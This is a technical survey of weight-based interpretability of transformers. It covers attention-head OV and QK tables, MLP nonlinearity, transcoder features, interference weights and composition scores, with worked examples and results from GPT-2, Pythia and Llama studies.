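*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) hypothesizes that, in real models, one unit of attention may be spread over several heads, and one head may contain several units. It cites studies of language models in which several heads jointly produce an interpretable feature. It also raises the question of why induction heads are an exception, since a single head usually performs most of the induction.

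Sharing may also cross layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 of their 18-layer model. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. If the same information is spread over distant layers, then even adding up the tables of all heads in one layer would capture only part of it. However, the experiment measured shared content in the values, which doesn't establish that the heads do a common job.

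### What a single component can't reveal

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that some parts of a transformer can be uninformative about the whole. They call a method "myopic" if it examines individual components in isolation. Their models include MLP layers, but the lesson applies to reading heads one at a time.

Wen and colleagues use as their test case a language of balanced brackets of several types, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model must know the type of the last unmatched opening one. A head could attend to that bracket, but they prove that a two-layer model with uniform attention can also generate such a language at any length. If the first layer records each bracket's type and depth, the second can attend equally to everything, provided each matched pair contributes vectors that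 cancel. Only the contributions of the unmatched brackets remain, and the model needs the deepest of these brackets.

They also trained two-layer models with one head per layer. All were at least 97% accurate on texts like those in training, but most didn't attend mainly to the last unmatched bracket. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on a test string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to record exactly bracket type and depth.

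Their theorem about weights starts from a large transformer with random weights and four times as many layers as a target model. If the large model is wide enough, then with high probability it can be made to approximate the target as closely as desired just by setting some of its weights to zero. Half of its layers together approximate the target, and the other half, which can be at any depth, pass their input through almost unchanged.

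If two target models compute different functions, we can pick any one weight matrix in the large model and arrange for it to be in an idle layer for both targets. With high probability, there are then two pruned models that approximate the two targets but have exactly the same numbers in that matrix, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting it alone.

The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Wen and colleagues add that interpretable attention patterns can still emerge, and that their results don't contradict work on circuits such as that of Elhage and colleagues. The theorem also concerns one matrix at a time, and someone who reads all the weights of the two pruned models could find where they differ. A full path expansion uses every matrix on every route, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A label based on one head's W_OV is more vulnerable to it,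 because the same matrix could matter a great deal in one model and hardly at all in another.

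## Why MLP layers stop the multiplication, and why features do not fully restore it

Path expansion works because a matrix treats the parts of a sum separately: M(u + v) = Mu + Mv. Every route that enters the matrix comes out as its own term. Activation functions don't have this property. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so

ReLU(1 + (−1)) = 0

ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1

Each neuron in an MLP layer takes in a single number, which adds up contributions from the token embedding and from every earlier head. Suppose a head contributes −1. How much this changes the neuron's output depends on what the embedding contributes:

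| Embedding contributes | Output without the head | Output with the head | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single table entry for the head can be right in all three rows, so the product of layers no longer splits into independent paths.

This also makes MLPs useful. A single head that has learned "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" also makes "keep ... in bay" more likely. A neuron can avoid this error if it receives 1 when the current token is "in", another 1 when a head attends fully to "keep", and a constant −1. Its output is then 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise, so it can raise the logit of "mind" only after "keep ... in". The output for both words plus the output for neither is 1, while the output for "in" alone plus the output for "keep" alone is 0. The two sums would be equal if the words acted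 separately.

### Why freezing helps less than it does for attention

The softmax in an attention head is nonlinear too, but once we fix the attention pattern, the rest of the head is a linear map. We can try the same trick with ReLU. Run the model on a text, record which neurons have positive input at some position, and hold that record fixed. The MLP layer then becomes a matrix:

W_out D W_in

W_in and W_out are the layer's two weight matrices, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every other. (For smoother activation functions, D holds the ratio of each neuron's output to its input.)

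This is exact for the recorded text, but a different text gives a different D. When the text changes, an attention head weights its sources differently but keeps the same OV table, while the frozen MLP's table itself changes. A layer with 3,072 neurons, the usual number for a residual stream of width 768, has 2^3072 possible versions of D.

We can also think of the layer as 3,072 fixed rank-one matrices, one per neuron, which D switches on and off. This description would be manageable if each neuron's matrix made sense by itself.

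### What survives in a one-layer model with an MLP

Elhage and colleagues worked out how far the multiplication can go in a one-layer model with an MLP. Everything up to the activation function is the same as in an attention-only model, so the inputs to the neurons at position *i* are

W_in W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_in W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The table W_in W_E shows how strongly each current token excites or inhibits each neuron. For each head h, the table W_in W_OV^h W_E shows the same for the tokens that head attends to. After the activation function, W_U W_out gives the effect of each neuron's output on each logit. The direct path and the ordinary OV tables also still apply, because the residual stream carries their terms past the MLP.

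With 12 heads, there are 13 tables into the neurons and one out of them. Each has about 154 million entries, so the 14 tables combined are smaller than one head's OV table. For the "keep" neuron above, "in" would stand out in the table for current tokens, "keep" in a head's table, and "mind" in the output table. These entries, the constant −1 and the activation function describe the neuron completely.

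In a deeper model, the last MLP layer still affects the logits linearly. But a neuron in an earlier layer also affects later neurons, each of which applies an activation function to its total input.

This helps only if a neuron has a single meaning. Suppose our neuron also responds to `open` followed by a comma in Python code, and raises the file mode `rb` as well as "mind". The input tables now list "keep", "in", `open` and the comma, and the output table lists "mind" and `rb`. The tables don't show which inputs belong with which output. On its own, the neuron also supports "keep ... in rb", and other neurons have to cancel this mistake. Every entry is correct, but a reader has to look at many neurons at once to learn much about the model.

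Elhage and colleagues found most MLP neurons hard to interpret, though they had reasons to hope that each would have a single meaning. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should make each one more likely to have its own role. There are also four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions, and information can bypass the neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. By February 2023, Olah could cite work by another group showing that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things.

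MLPs hold two thirds of a layer's weights, and not all of the remaining third is readable either, because many heads operate on MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues found circuits in large models that involve only heads and embeddings, but they expected to understand only a small part of these models this way.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested this diagnosis by removing the activation function and using bilinear layers, which apply two linear maps to the same vector and multiply the results entry by entry. Each output is then a fixed weighted sum of products of two inputs. From the weights of a small digit classifier, without running it, they extracted stroke patterns and constructed image masks that made it misread digits. In deeper language models they still relied on features learned from data, so the activation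 function seems to be only part of the obstacle.

### The switch to a behavioural definition

In March 2022, less than three months after "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the same group published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which covers 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, most of which have MLPs. The paper describes analysing weights and eigenvalues as "much more complicated" in large models with MLPs, so it defines induction heads by their behaviour.

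The test again uses repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token after the earlier copy of the current one, and it must raise that token's logit. This definition does not specify the mechanism, so it covers heads that use a previous-token head, heads that retrieve a position instead, and heads that do something broader on ordinary text. One head in a 40-layer model scored 0.85 for attending to the right place in random sequences, but only 0.20 for copying. When the same sentences appeared in English, French and German, this head attended to the earlier translation of the next word to be written. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further. A token-by-token table could not show this behaviour if the head matches words by meaning.

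Without a reading of the weights, the group argued from experiments that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning. They measured this as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In small models they removed heads one at a time. They did not do so in the full-sized models, since the cost of removing every head in turn grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger costs about 21 times as much. For those models the main evidence was timing: induction heads form in the same short period of training in which in-context learning improves. The researchers graded their evidence separately for each type of model:

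| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The researchers also graded each argument separately. In small models with MLPs, they graded the mechanistic argument "strong" for the weaker claim that induction heads do some of the in-context learning, although they said they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in any model with MLP layers. The grade makes sense only because part of this argument doesn't use weights. If a head has been seen to continue repeated sequences, it must help at least where a text repeats itself. They graded the mechanistic argument "weak" for the claim that induction heads do most of the in-context learning.

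### Replacing neurons with learned features

Even if each neuron has several meanings, other units may have only one. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. On this view, a neuron looks confusing because it takes part in many features. A researcher could then try to find the features and read the connections between them.

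One tool for this is the transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using many more units, only a few of which are active at any time. Each unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. A feature still has an activation function, but if it has a single meaning, we can read its inputs and outputs the way we hoped to read a neuron's.

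Suppose that *s* is a feature in one layer and *t* a feature in a later one. The virtual weight between them is

V_st = (decoder of *s*) · (encoder of *t*)

If V_st is 0.4 and *s* is active with strength 3, then *s* adds 1.2 to the input of *t* by the direct route. Apart from normalisation, this amount does not depend on the text. Other routes go through attention heads, so their contributions depend on where the heads attend.

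In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant in which each feature can write to all later MLP outputs, so the virtual weight sums several decoder vectors. They trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model. When these features replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of the test cases, so the features only approximate the MLPs. The features also come from recorded activations, so an analysis that starts with them is not strictly weight-only.

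The features may also be closer to neurons than their number suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many are "neurons in disguise". In one case, where a model predicts the word "red", the researchers could rebuild the decoder vector of each of two features from just four neurons. They took this as evidence that a feature can combine several polysemantic neurons into one clear concept, as a transcoder is meant to do.

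Even with good features, the virtual weights were hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that makes the model say the name of a game, and many of its strongest connections were to features that had nothing obvious to do with games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They called this result suggestive because a larger sample might have shown some of these pairs active together.

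### Three features in two dimensions

Such connections are called interference weights. They are virtual weights that don't help the model and exist because many features share too few dimensions. Three features in a two-dimensional stream are enough to produce them.

Suppose a layer writes the features along three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

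A later layer should read each feature separately, and it uses the same three directions to do so. The virtual weights are the dot products:

| Read ↓ / written → | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the 1s on the diagonal are wanted, and the six other entries are interference. No choice of directions can remove all the interference, because the wanted table is the identity matrix, which has rank 3, and everything that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2. The squares of a matrix's entries add up to at least the square of its diagonal sum divided by its rank, here 3²/2 = 4.5. The diagonal accounts for 3, so the squares of the six other entries add up to at least 1.5, or 0.25 each on average. Entries of ±0.5 are therefore the best possible, even if the later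 layer reads along different directions from those used for writing.

For *n* features in *d* dimensions, the same argument gives a typical unwanted entry of at least

√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

when the wanted entries are 1. With a million features in 768 dimensions this is only about 0.036, but each feature now has 999,999 unwanted connections, and some will be much larger than is typical.

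This does little harm if a model's features are rarely active together. When only feature 1 is active, the later layer receives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the layer receives 0.5 for each instead of 1. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together only about 0.03% of the time, so the benefit of storing a third feature can easily outweigh these errors.

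ReLU alone doesn't remove positive interference. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon have virtual weights of about 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours. Adding a constant of −0.31 at each reader cancels the interference from a neighbour, but it also reduces the wanted signal from 1 to 0.69. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned to use negative constants in this way.

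### Separating the two kinds in a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using networks where the right answer is known. They asked readers to treat the note like a colleague's preliminary experiments. Their simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and has to recover them, so the wanted connections run from each feature to itself.

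They considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between each virtual weight and the ideal weight a network would learn if it could set every connection between features independently. The second removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the change in loss; if the loss doesn't rise, the weight wasn't helping.

In the three-feature example, the definitions agree. The ideal weight from feature 2 to feature 3 is 0, so the actual weight of −0.5 is all interference. Removing it changes nothing when only feature 2 is active, because ReLU gives 0 either way. When features 2 and 3 are both active, removing it moves the reading for feature 3 from 0.5 to the correct value of 1. So removing the weight sometimes reduces the loss and never increases it.

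The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the ideal weight is 2 and the observed weight is 1.5. The first definition counts the −0.5 difference as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as useful because removing it would make the model worse.

When Olah and colleagues trained the simple network twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also larger, so a size threshold would have largely separated the two kinds. To get a harder case, they put 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to imitate a more complicated set of connections. In that network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real models.

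Neither definition is practical for a large model. With 30 million features, the largest number Ameisen and colleagues trained, there are about 900 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tried substitutes that take less compute: the size of the weight, its average effect, its average effect on strongly active targets, and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as useful if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The substitutes looked much more promising when they were scored more on finding important weights than on finding all of them.

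Only the size of the weight can be computed without data. The observed weights can be treated as a compressed version of a larger, mostly empty table, but the standard methods for reconstructing that table assume that each of its entries adds its own share to the observed weights. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie in opposite directions along a single dimension and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding a 2 for each would give a weight of 4.

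### Using statistics to filter the connections

The average effects in that list go back to a method in *Circuit Tracing*. It multiplies each virtual weight by a number that measures how active the source is when the target is active:

V_st × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the two features' activations over a large sample of text. If the features never occur together, the result is zero, however large the virtual weight. After this correction, many more of the game-name feature's top connections made sense.

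But the correction can dominate the original weight. A weight of 5 with a factor of 0.001 becomes 0.005, while a weight of 0.05 with a factor of 4 becomes 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues saw many tiny virtual weights rank near the top for this reason, so the ranking reflects the text sample at least as much as the weights. They also got readable connections without the correction by restricting the analysis to features active on two-digit additions. That works by leaving out what the features do elsewhere, the kind of narrowing Olah had warned about.

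Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to do without a dataset at this stage. They assume that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than a feature's other connections. Their method, WeightLens, collects the tokens with such connections to a feature, runs the model on them, and keeps only those that activate the feature. On features that depend on single tokens, its descriptions matched or beat those of methods that use large text samples. The method doesn't cover features that depend on context, and there is no comparable check for the tokens a feature promotes in the output.

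That missing check matters, because the strongest connection to an output token can be pure interference.

### A complete count in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic examined every virtual weight in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four heads, 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and no normalisation or biases. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP, and a correction term makes up for its errors, so the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

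The expansion has six families of weights. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens plus 1,024 positions, because this model adds position vectors to the stream.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, direct | 21 million |
| Inputs to logits, through the heads | 84 million |
| Inputs to features, direct | 21 million |
| Inputs to features, through the heads | 84 million |
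| Features to logits | 17 million |
| Pairs of inputs in the QK tables | 105 million |
| Total | 331 million |

The original model has 2.9 million weights, so the expansion is more than 100 times larger.

Turner, Wu and Batson gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's output probabilities, in either direction. For a weight *w* into a logit, this is approximately

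½ *w*² × average of *s*² *p*(1 − *p*)

where *s* is how active the source is and *p* is the probability the model gives the target token. A large weight can still have very little effect. If one weight is twice as large as another, but its target has a probability of one in a million instead of 30%, it is about 50,000 times less effective. This is roughly what happens to the large weight from "IN" to "utions". Other parts of the model vote against "utions" so strongly that the weight hardly matters. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN".

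The other score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For a weight into a logit, removal changes the loss at each position by

log(1 − *p*(1 − e^(−*sw*)))

plus *sw* if the target really is the next token. For a positive weight, the logarithm is always negative, so removing the weight reduces the loss whenever the target isn't the next token. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, that weight is harmful every time it has an effect.

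Most weights are less clear-cut. For example, a weight of 3 into a token with a probability of 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.00095 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) each time the token fails to appear, and lowers it by almost 3 nats each time it does. The weight is helpful even if the token appears only about once in 3,000 times, so it can take a great deal of text to tell helpful weights from harmful ones. The researchers used about 537 million tokens to measure effectiveness and a billion to estimate helpfulness for random samples of weights.

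Sorting by effectiveness improved the list for "IN", bringing capitalised continuations such as "T" and "E" to the top. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest raw weights were already the helpful ones. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest raw weights pointed to Arabic script, and some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones after sorting.

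One feature shows how misleading a single family of weights can be. It is active on line breaks in code, but its largest direct weights come from positions, and the contributions from positions through the heads almost exactly cancel these. The direct weight from the line-break token is weak, and the direct weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Attention to code-like tokens earlier in the text activates the feature, and the negative weights stop other whitespace from activating it.

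Across the whole model, almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight in the sample was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weights of medium effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the score could not be used to distinguish them.

The researchers then deleted weights, starting with the least effective:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
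|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 3.38, so removing 70% of the weights does almost no damage. But the remaining 99 million weights are still 34 times as many as in the original model. Keeping only 1%, which is about the original number, made predictions much worse.

A better score probably wouldn't change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. About 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, might be enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6%, or 45 million, might be enough to keep 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more harm.

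Both scores depend on data because they are averages over text. The weights show that "IN" is connected to "utions", but showing that this connection is useless takes data, and the data can show it only for text like the training data. On more unusual text, where the rest of the model no longer suppresses "utions", the same weight could change the output. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They thought alignment research could probably mostly ignore such weights, but said that this needs serious scrutiny.

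Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the main problem is the choice of units. A model can have many connections between tokens and features but far fewer between other units. For example, if it first sorts tokens into those that end words and those that begin them, one connection between the two groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. They did not find such units for their model. Even with such units, a reader would still have to work out how tokens compete for attention in the softmax.

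## What weight-only analysis does in full-sized models

Nobody can read every path through a model with dozens of attention and MLP layers. Researchers who work from the weights therefore pick one kind of product, such as the attention scores in the first layer or the overlap between pairs of heads, and compute it throughout the model. They then usually run the model to see how much the weight analysis missed.

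### The first attention layer of GPT-2

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". Interpretability researchers think that the first layers of a language model rejoin such pieces, a step called detokenization. Most of the evidence came from running models on chosen words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) looks for the mechanism in the weights of the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

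GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, and its queries and keys have biases. If we multiply out an attention score and drop everything that is the same for all sources, six terms remain:

| Term | Depends on | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Token with token | both tokens | Joins word pieces in some heads, matches identical tokens in others |
| Position with position | both positions | Rises and falls in waves, and is high near the current position |
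| Query bias with position | source position | Rises steadily along the text |
| Query bias with token | source token | Higher for rare tokens in several heads |
| Token with position, and position with token | one of each | Contribute less than the others |

The first term is the QK table. Of the 50,257 candidate source tokens in head 7, " sap" scores highest for "iens" (as in " sapiens"), followed by "Al" (as in "Aliens"). For " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Head 1 instead gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, which doesn't help join different pieces.

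To compare the heads, Kamoda and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a large sample of web text and measured how well each head's scores pick out the pairs that occur. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1 scored 0.40. This step uses text statistics but doesn't involve running the model.

The pieces of a word are also next to each other. The two terms that depend only on positions add up to a preference for nearby tokens, and the waves almost disappear after the softmax. GPT-2 learned its position vectors from scratch, so this preference comes from training.

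Layer normalisation shrinks the first token's raw scores, because its position vector has an unusually large spread and is therefore divided by a larger number. If the divisor is ten times larger, a raw score of −10 becomes −1, well above that of a token whose score stays at −10. The researchers suggest that this makes the first token a default target for heads with nothing better to attend to. In longer texts, the steadily rising position term can outweigh this effect.

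They then ran the model on web text and recorded how the heads attended from position 500. Head 7 behaved much as the position terms predict, but head 1 did not, because its scores for identical tokens reach well over 100, while its position scores vary by only about 40. The error came from using only the position terms, not from the weights, since the six terms together give the exact score.

The first layer is by far the easiest to analyze this way. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 positions, so only about 51 million different vectors can enter the layer, one for each token at each position, and we can calculate each vector's divisor in advance. From the second layer on, the vector at a position depends on all the text before it. GPT-2's older design also helps, because its position vectors are a separate part of the stream. Models with rotary encoding have no such vectors, and recent models such as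 Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in these layers.

The explanation is incomplete even in the first layer. A word that is already a single token doesn't need to be joined with its neighbors, so the model should switch off the attention to nearby tokens for it. Kamoda and colleagues leave open where the model does this.

### OV tables in later layers

In later layers, the vector at "France" is no longer just the embedding of "France". Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, computed the ordinary OV tables anyway for all heads in six models, the largest of which, Llama-3.1 70B, has 80 layers of 64 heads. In later layers, such a table is useful only if the vectors still resemble the original embeddings enough for the head to produce similar outputs.

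They tested each table for 20 known relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, instead of sorting for large entries. For each country, they checked whether its capital was among the output tokens that the head raises most (the top 10 in most models, the top 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). A head counted as implementing the relation if this held for at least 15% of the pairs. The threshold is low, but they chose it after comparing the results with those of random heads.

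They checked the tables with two kinds of runs. In the first, they gave the model short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last word. When each head in Llama-3.1 8B could attend only to that word, the correlations between the scores from the weights and the scores from these runs were mostly between 0.71 and 0.95. With normal attention, many correlations stayed about the same, but the one for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Some heads apparently behave differently depending on the context, which a fixed table can't show.

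In the second kind of run, they removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and asked the model questions that depend on that relation. Accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0, compared with 95% when they removed random heads, and accuracy on control tasks was unaffected. The heads for comparatives such as "faster" were less specialised. Removing them cut accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but also cut accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%.

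These results are better than one might expect given the problems with deep models. However, the test covers only relations between single tokens, and someone has to list those relations beforehand. To find other functions, Elhelo and Geva picked the tokens that each head's OV matrix amplifies most and had a language model describe the resulting pairs. This gave a description for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

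### A map of every possible connection

The OV tables describe heads one at a time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) maps which components can pass information to which, covering heads, individual MLP neurons, and the embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 small has about 630 million pairs of a component that writes and a later one that reads, and Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion. Nearly all are pairs of neurons. The calculation takes only 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card, because the matrix products are rearranged so that most of the computation happens at the width of a head.

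Wang scores each pair with the composition score, extended to components of any shape. For two neurons, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

As described earlier, the score's square is a weighted average of squared cosines. For random directions in a stream with *d* dimensions, each squared cosine averages exactly 1/*d*, because a direction's squared cosines with *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is special. The squared score therefore also averages 1/*d* by chance, whatever the shape and strength of the components. Wang also derives the exact variance, so each pair's distance from chance can be expressed in standard deviations.

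In GPT-2 small, most pairs of heads are far from chance:

| Type of composition | At least 2 standard deviations above chance | At least 2 below |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | 55% | 34% |
| Q-composition | 61% | 27% |
| V-composition | 25% | 65% |

In an untrained model, only 2–3% of pairs are that far from chance in either direction. In the two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, most K- and Q-composition pairs were above chance within the first thousand steps. Pairs below chance appeared later, and their number kept growing until the end of training. It is an open question why some heads compose less than chance would predict, especially in V-composition.

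Almost half of all head pairs are well above chance, so that test can't identify the important ones. Wang therefore compared each pair with others of the same type and the same number of layers apart, and kept those that stood out. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks then divided most of the heads into five groups.

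One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads. The strongest source of K-composition for each of the five was head 4.11, a known previous-token head in layer 4 (counting from 0). Wang thus recovered the wiring of a known circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a behaviour in advance. But identifying the induction heads, and therefore which group to look at, required the usual tests on running models.

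To check the group's role, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this improvement, while freezing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed 1.9%. Freezing only the group's five induction heads removed 60.8%. The other 25 heads, which a search for induction heads by behaviour had missed, do little individually but seem to include backups for copying.

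### Two directions whose deletion stops induction

Wang also used the weights to look for directions in the residual stream that matter for induction throughout the model. The method finds the ten directions that overlap most with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head and with the embedding and unembedding matrices, counting each matrix equally. It keeps the two that contain the most position information relative to token information, on the grounds that induction depends on position. It then deletes these two from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

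| Model | Share of induction removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of induction in these models. Wang left out a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because deleting two random directions removed 60–98% of its induction.

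The last column makes the result much less impressive for the Pythia models. A rise of 8.6 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 5,400 on average. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so after the deletion these models can hardly predict ordinary text, and it isn't surprising that they also stop copying. The deletion looks more selective in GPT-2 small, where it raised the loss by 1.6 nats. Removing the two directions along which the stream varies most, a standard choice based on activations, raised the loss by 7.0 nats and stopped slightly less induction.

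The method is also not purely weight-based in the Pythia models. They use rotary encoding and have no position vectors to compare with, so Wang estimated the position information by running the models on random tokens. Choosing directions by position matters a good deal. In Pythia-160m, choosing the two directions with the greatest overall overlap instead removed only 46% of induction.

### Does the strength of a direction matter?

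Yamagiwa and colleagues use the projection kernel instead of the composition score. The kernel ignores how strongly a head reads or writes along each direction, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to and the 64-dimensional space that another reads from. The result can be thought of as the number of dimensions the two spaces share. In GPT-2 small, it is 0 for perpendicular spaces, 64 for identical ones and about 5.3 for random ones.

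Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19. A researcher would look at these pairs first, so the choice of measure strongly affects which circuits seem to exist.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the projection kernel and the composition score against 36 heads in GPT-2 small known to help with the earlier puzzle of choosing between John and Mary. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and calculated what share of the heads near the top were among the 36, averaged over lists of different lengths. The projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because the 36 are a quarter of the model's 144 heads, so the composition score was hardly better than chance. The projection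 kernel also did better than the composition score in two other models with about half a billion parameters each. For V-composition in GPT-2 small, however, two general-purpose similarity measures did better than the projection kernel.

This test is somewhat unfair to the composition score because the 36 heads are known from a single task, so a highly ranked pair that does something else counts as a mistake. Wang got good results with the same score after comparing each pair only with similar pairs.

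The two studies also give different impressions of how far apart communicating heads are. Wang finds that linked heads are typically five layers apart and that links become more common with distance. Yamagiwa and colleagues also see many distant pairs near the top of the composition-score ranking, but think these pairs obscure the flow of information from layer to layer. Comparing scores can't establish which picture is closer to what the model does on real text.

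Their most useful find was head 4.7, which nobody had been looking for. It reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. They guessed that it attends mainly to the current token and passes on the information already there. When they ran the model, its attention pattern was close to that. It is unclear what the head adds, since the residual stream already carries the same information forward.

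A similar attempt to name heads by their vocabulary was less successful. When the researchers measured which tokens the heads promote on web text, they found no meaningful pattern, even for head 10.6, whose output directions overlap most with political words.

### Splitting a head into singular directions

A score for a pair of heads treats each head as a single unit, although one head can do several jobs. Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a matrix into simpler pieces. For an OV matrix, it gives

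W_OV = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

with at most 64 terms for a head of width 64. Each term measures how much of the stream vector lies along v, multiplies this number by the singular value σ, and writes the result along u. The v directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the u directions. For a QK matrix, each term adds σ(x_i · u)(v · x_j) to the attention score, so it links one property of the destination to one property of the source. If each of a head's functions used its own term, we could read them one at a time.

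Singular value decomposition isn't guaranteed to separate a head's functions. For example, a head might have two equally strong functions, one that reads direction a and writes p, and another that reads b and writes q. If p and q are perpendicular but a and b are 60 degrees apart, the decomposition returns one term that reads a + b and writes p + q, with a singular value of 1.22, and another that reads a − b and writes p − q, with a singular value of 0.71. Both terms mix the two functions. The split is right only if the functions are perpendicular on both the reading and the writing side, and even then it isn't unique if they are equally strong.

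Using only the weights, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and the two matrices of each MLP layer, into directions. To find which directions a task uses, they then trained a mask that gives each one a value between 0 and 1. The training rewards the masked model for matching the original model's predictions and penalises it for every direction it keeps. The discarded OV and MLP directions stay in the model but receive their input from an altered prompt.

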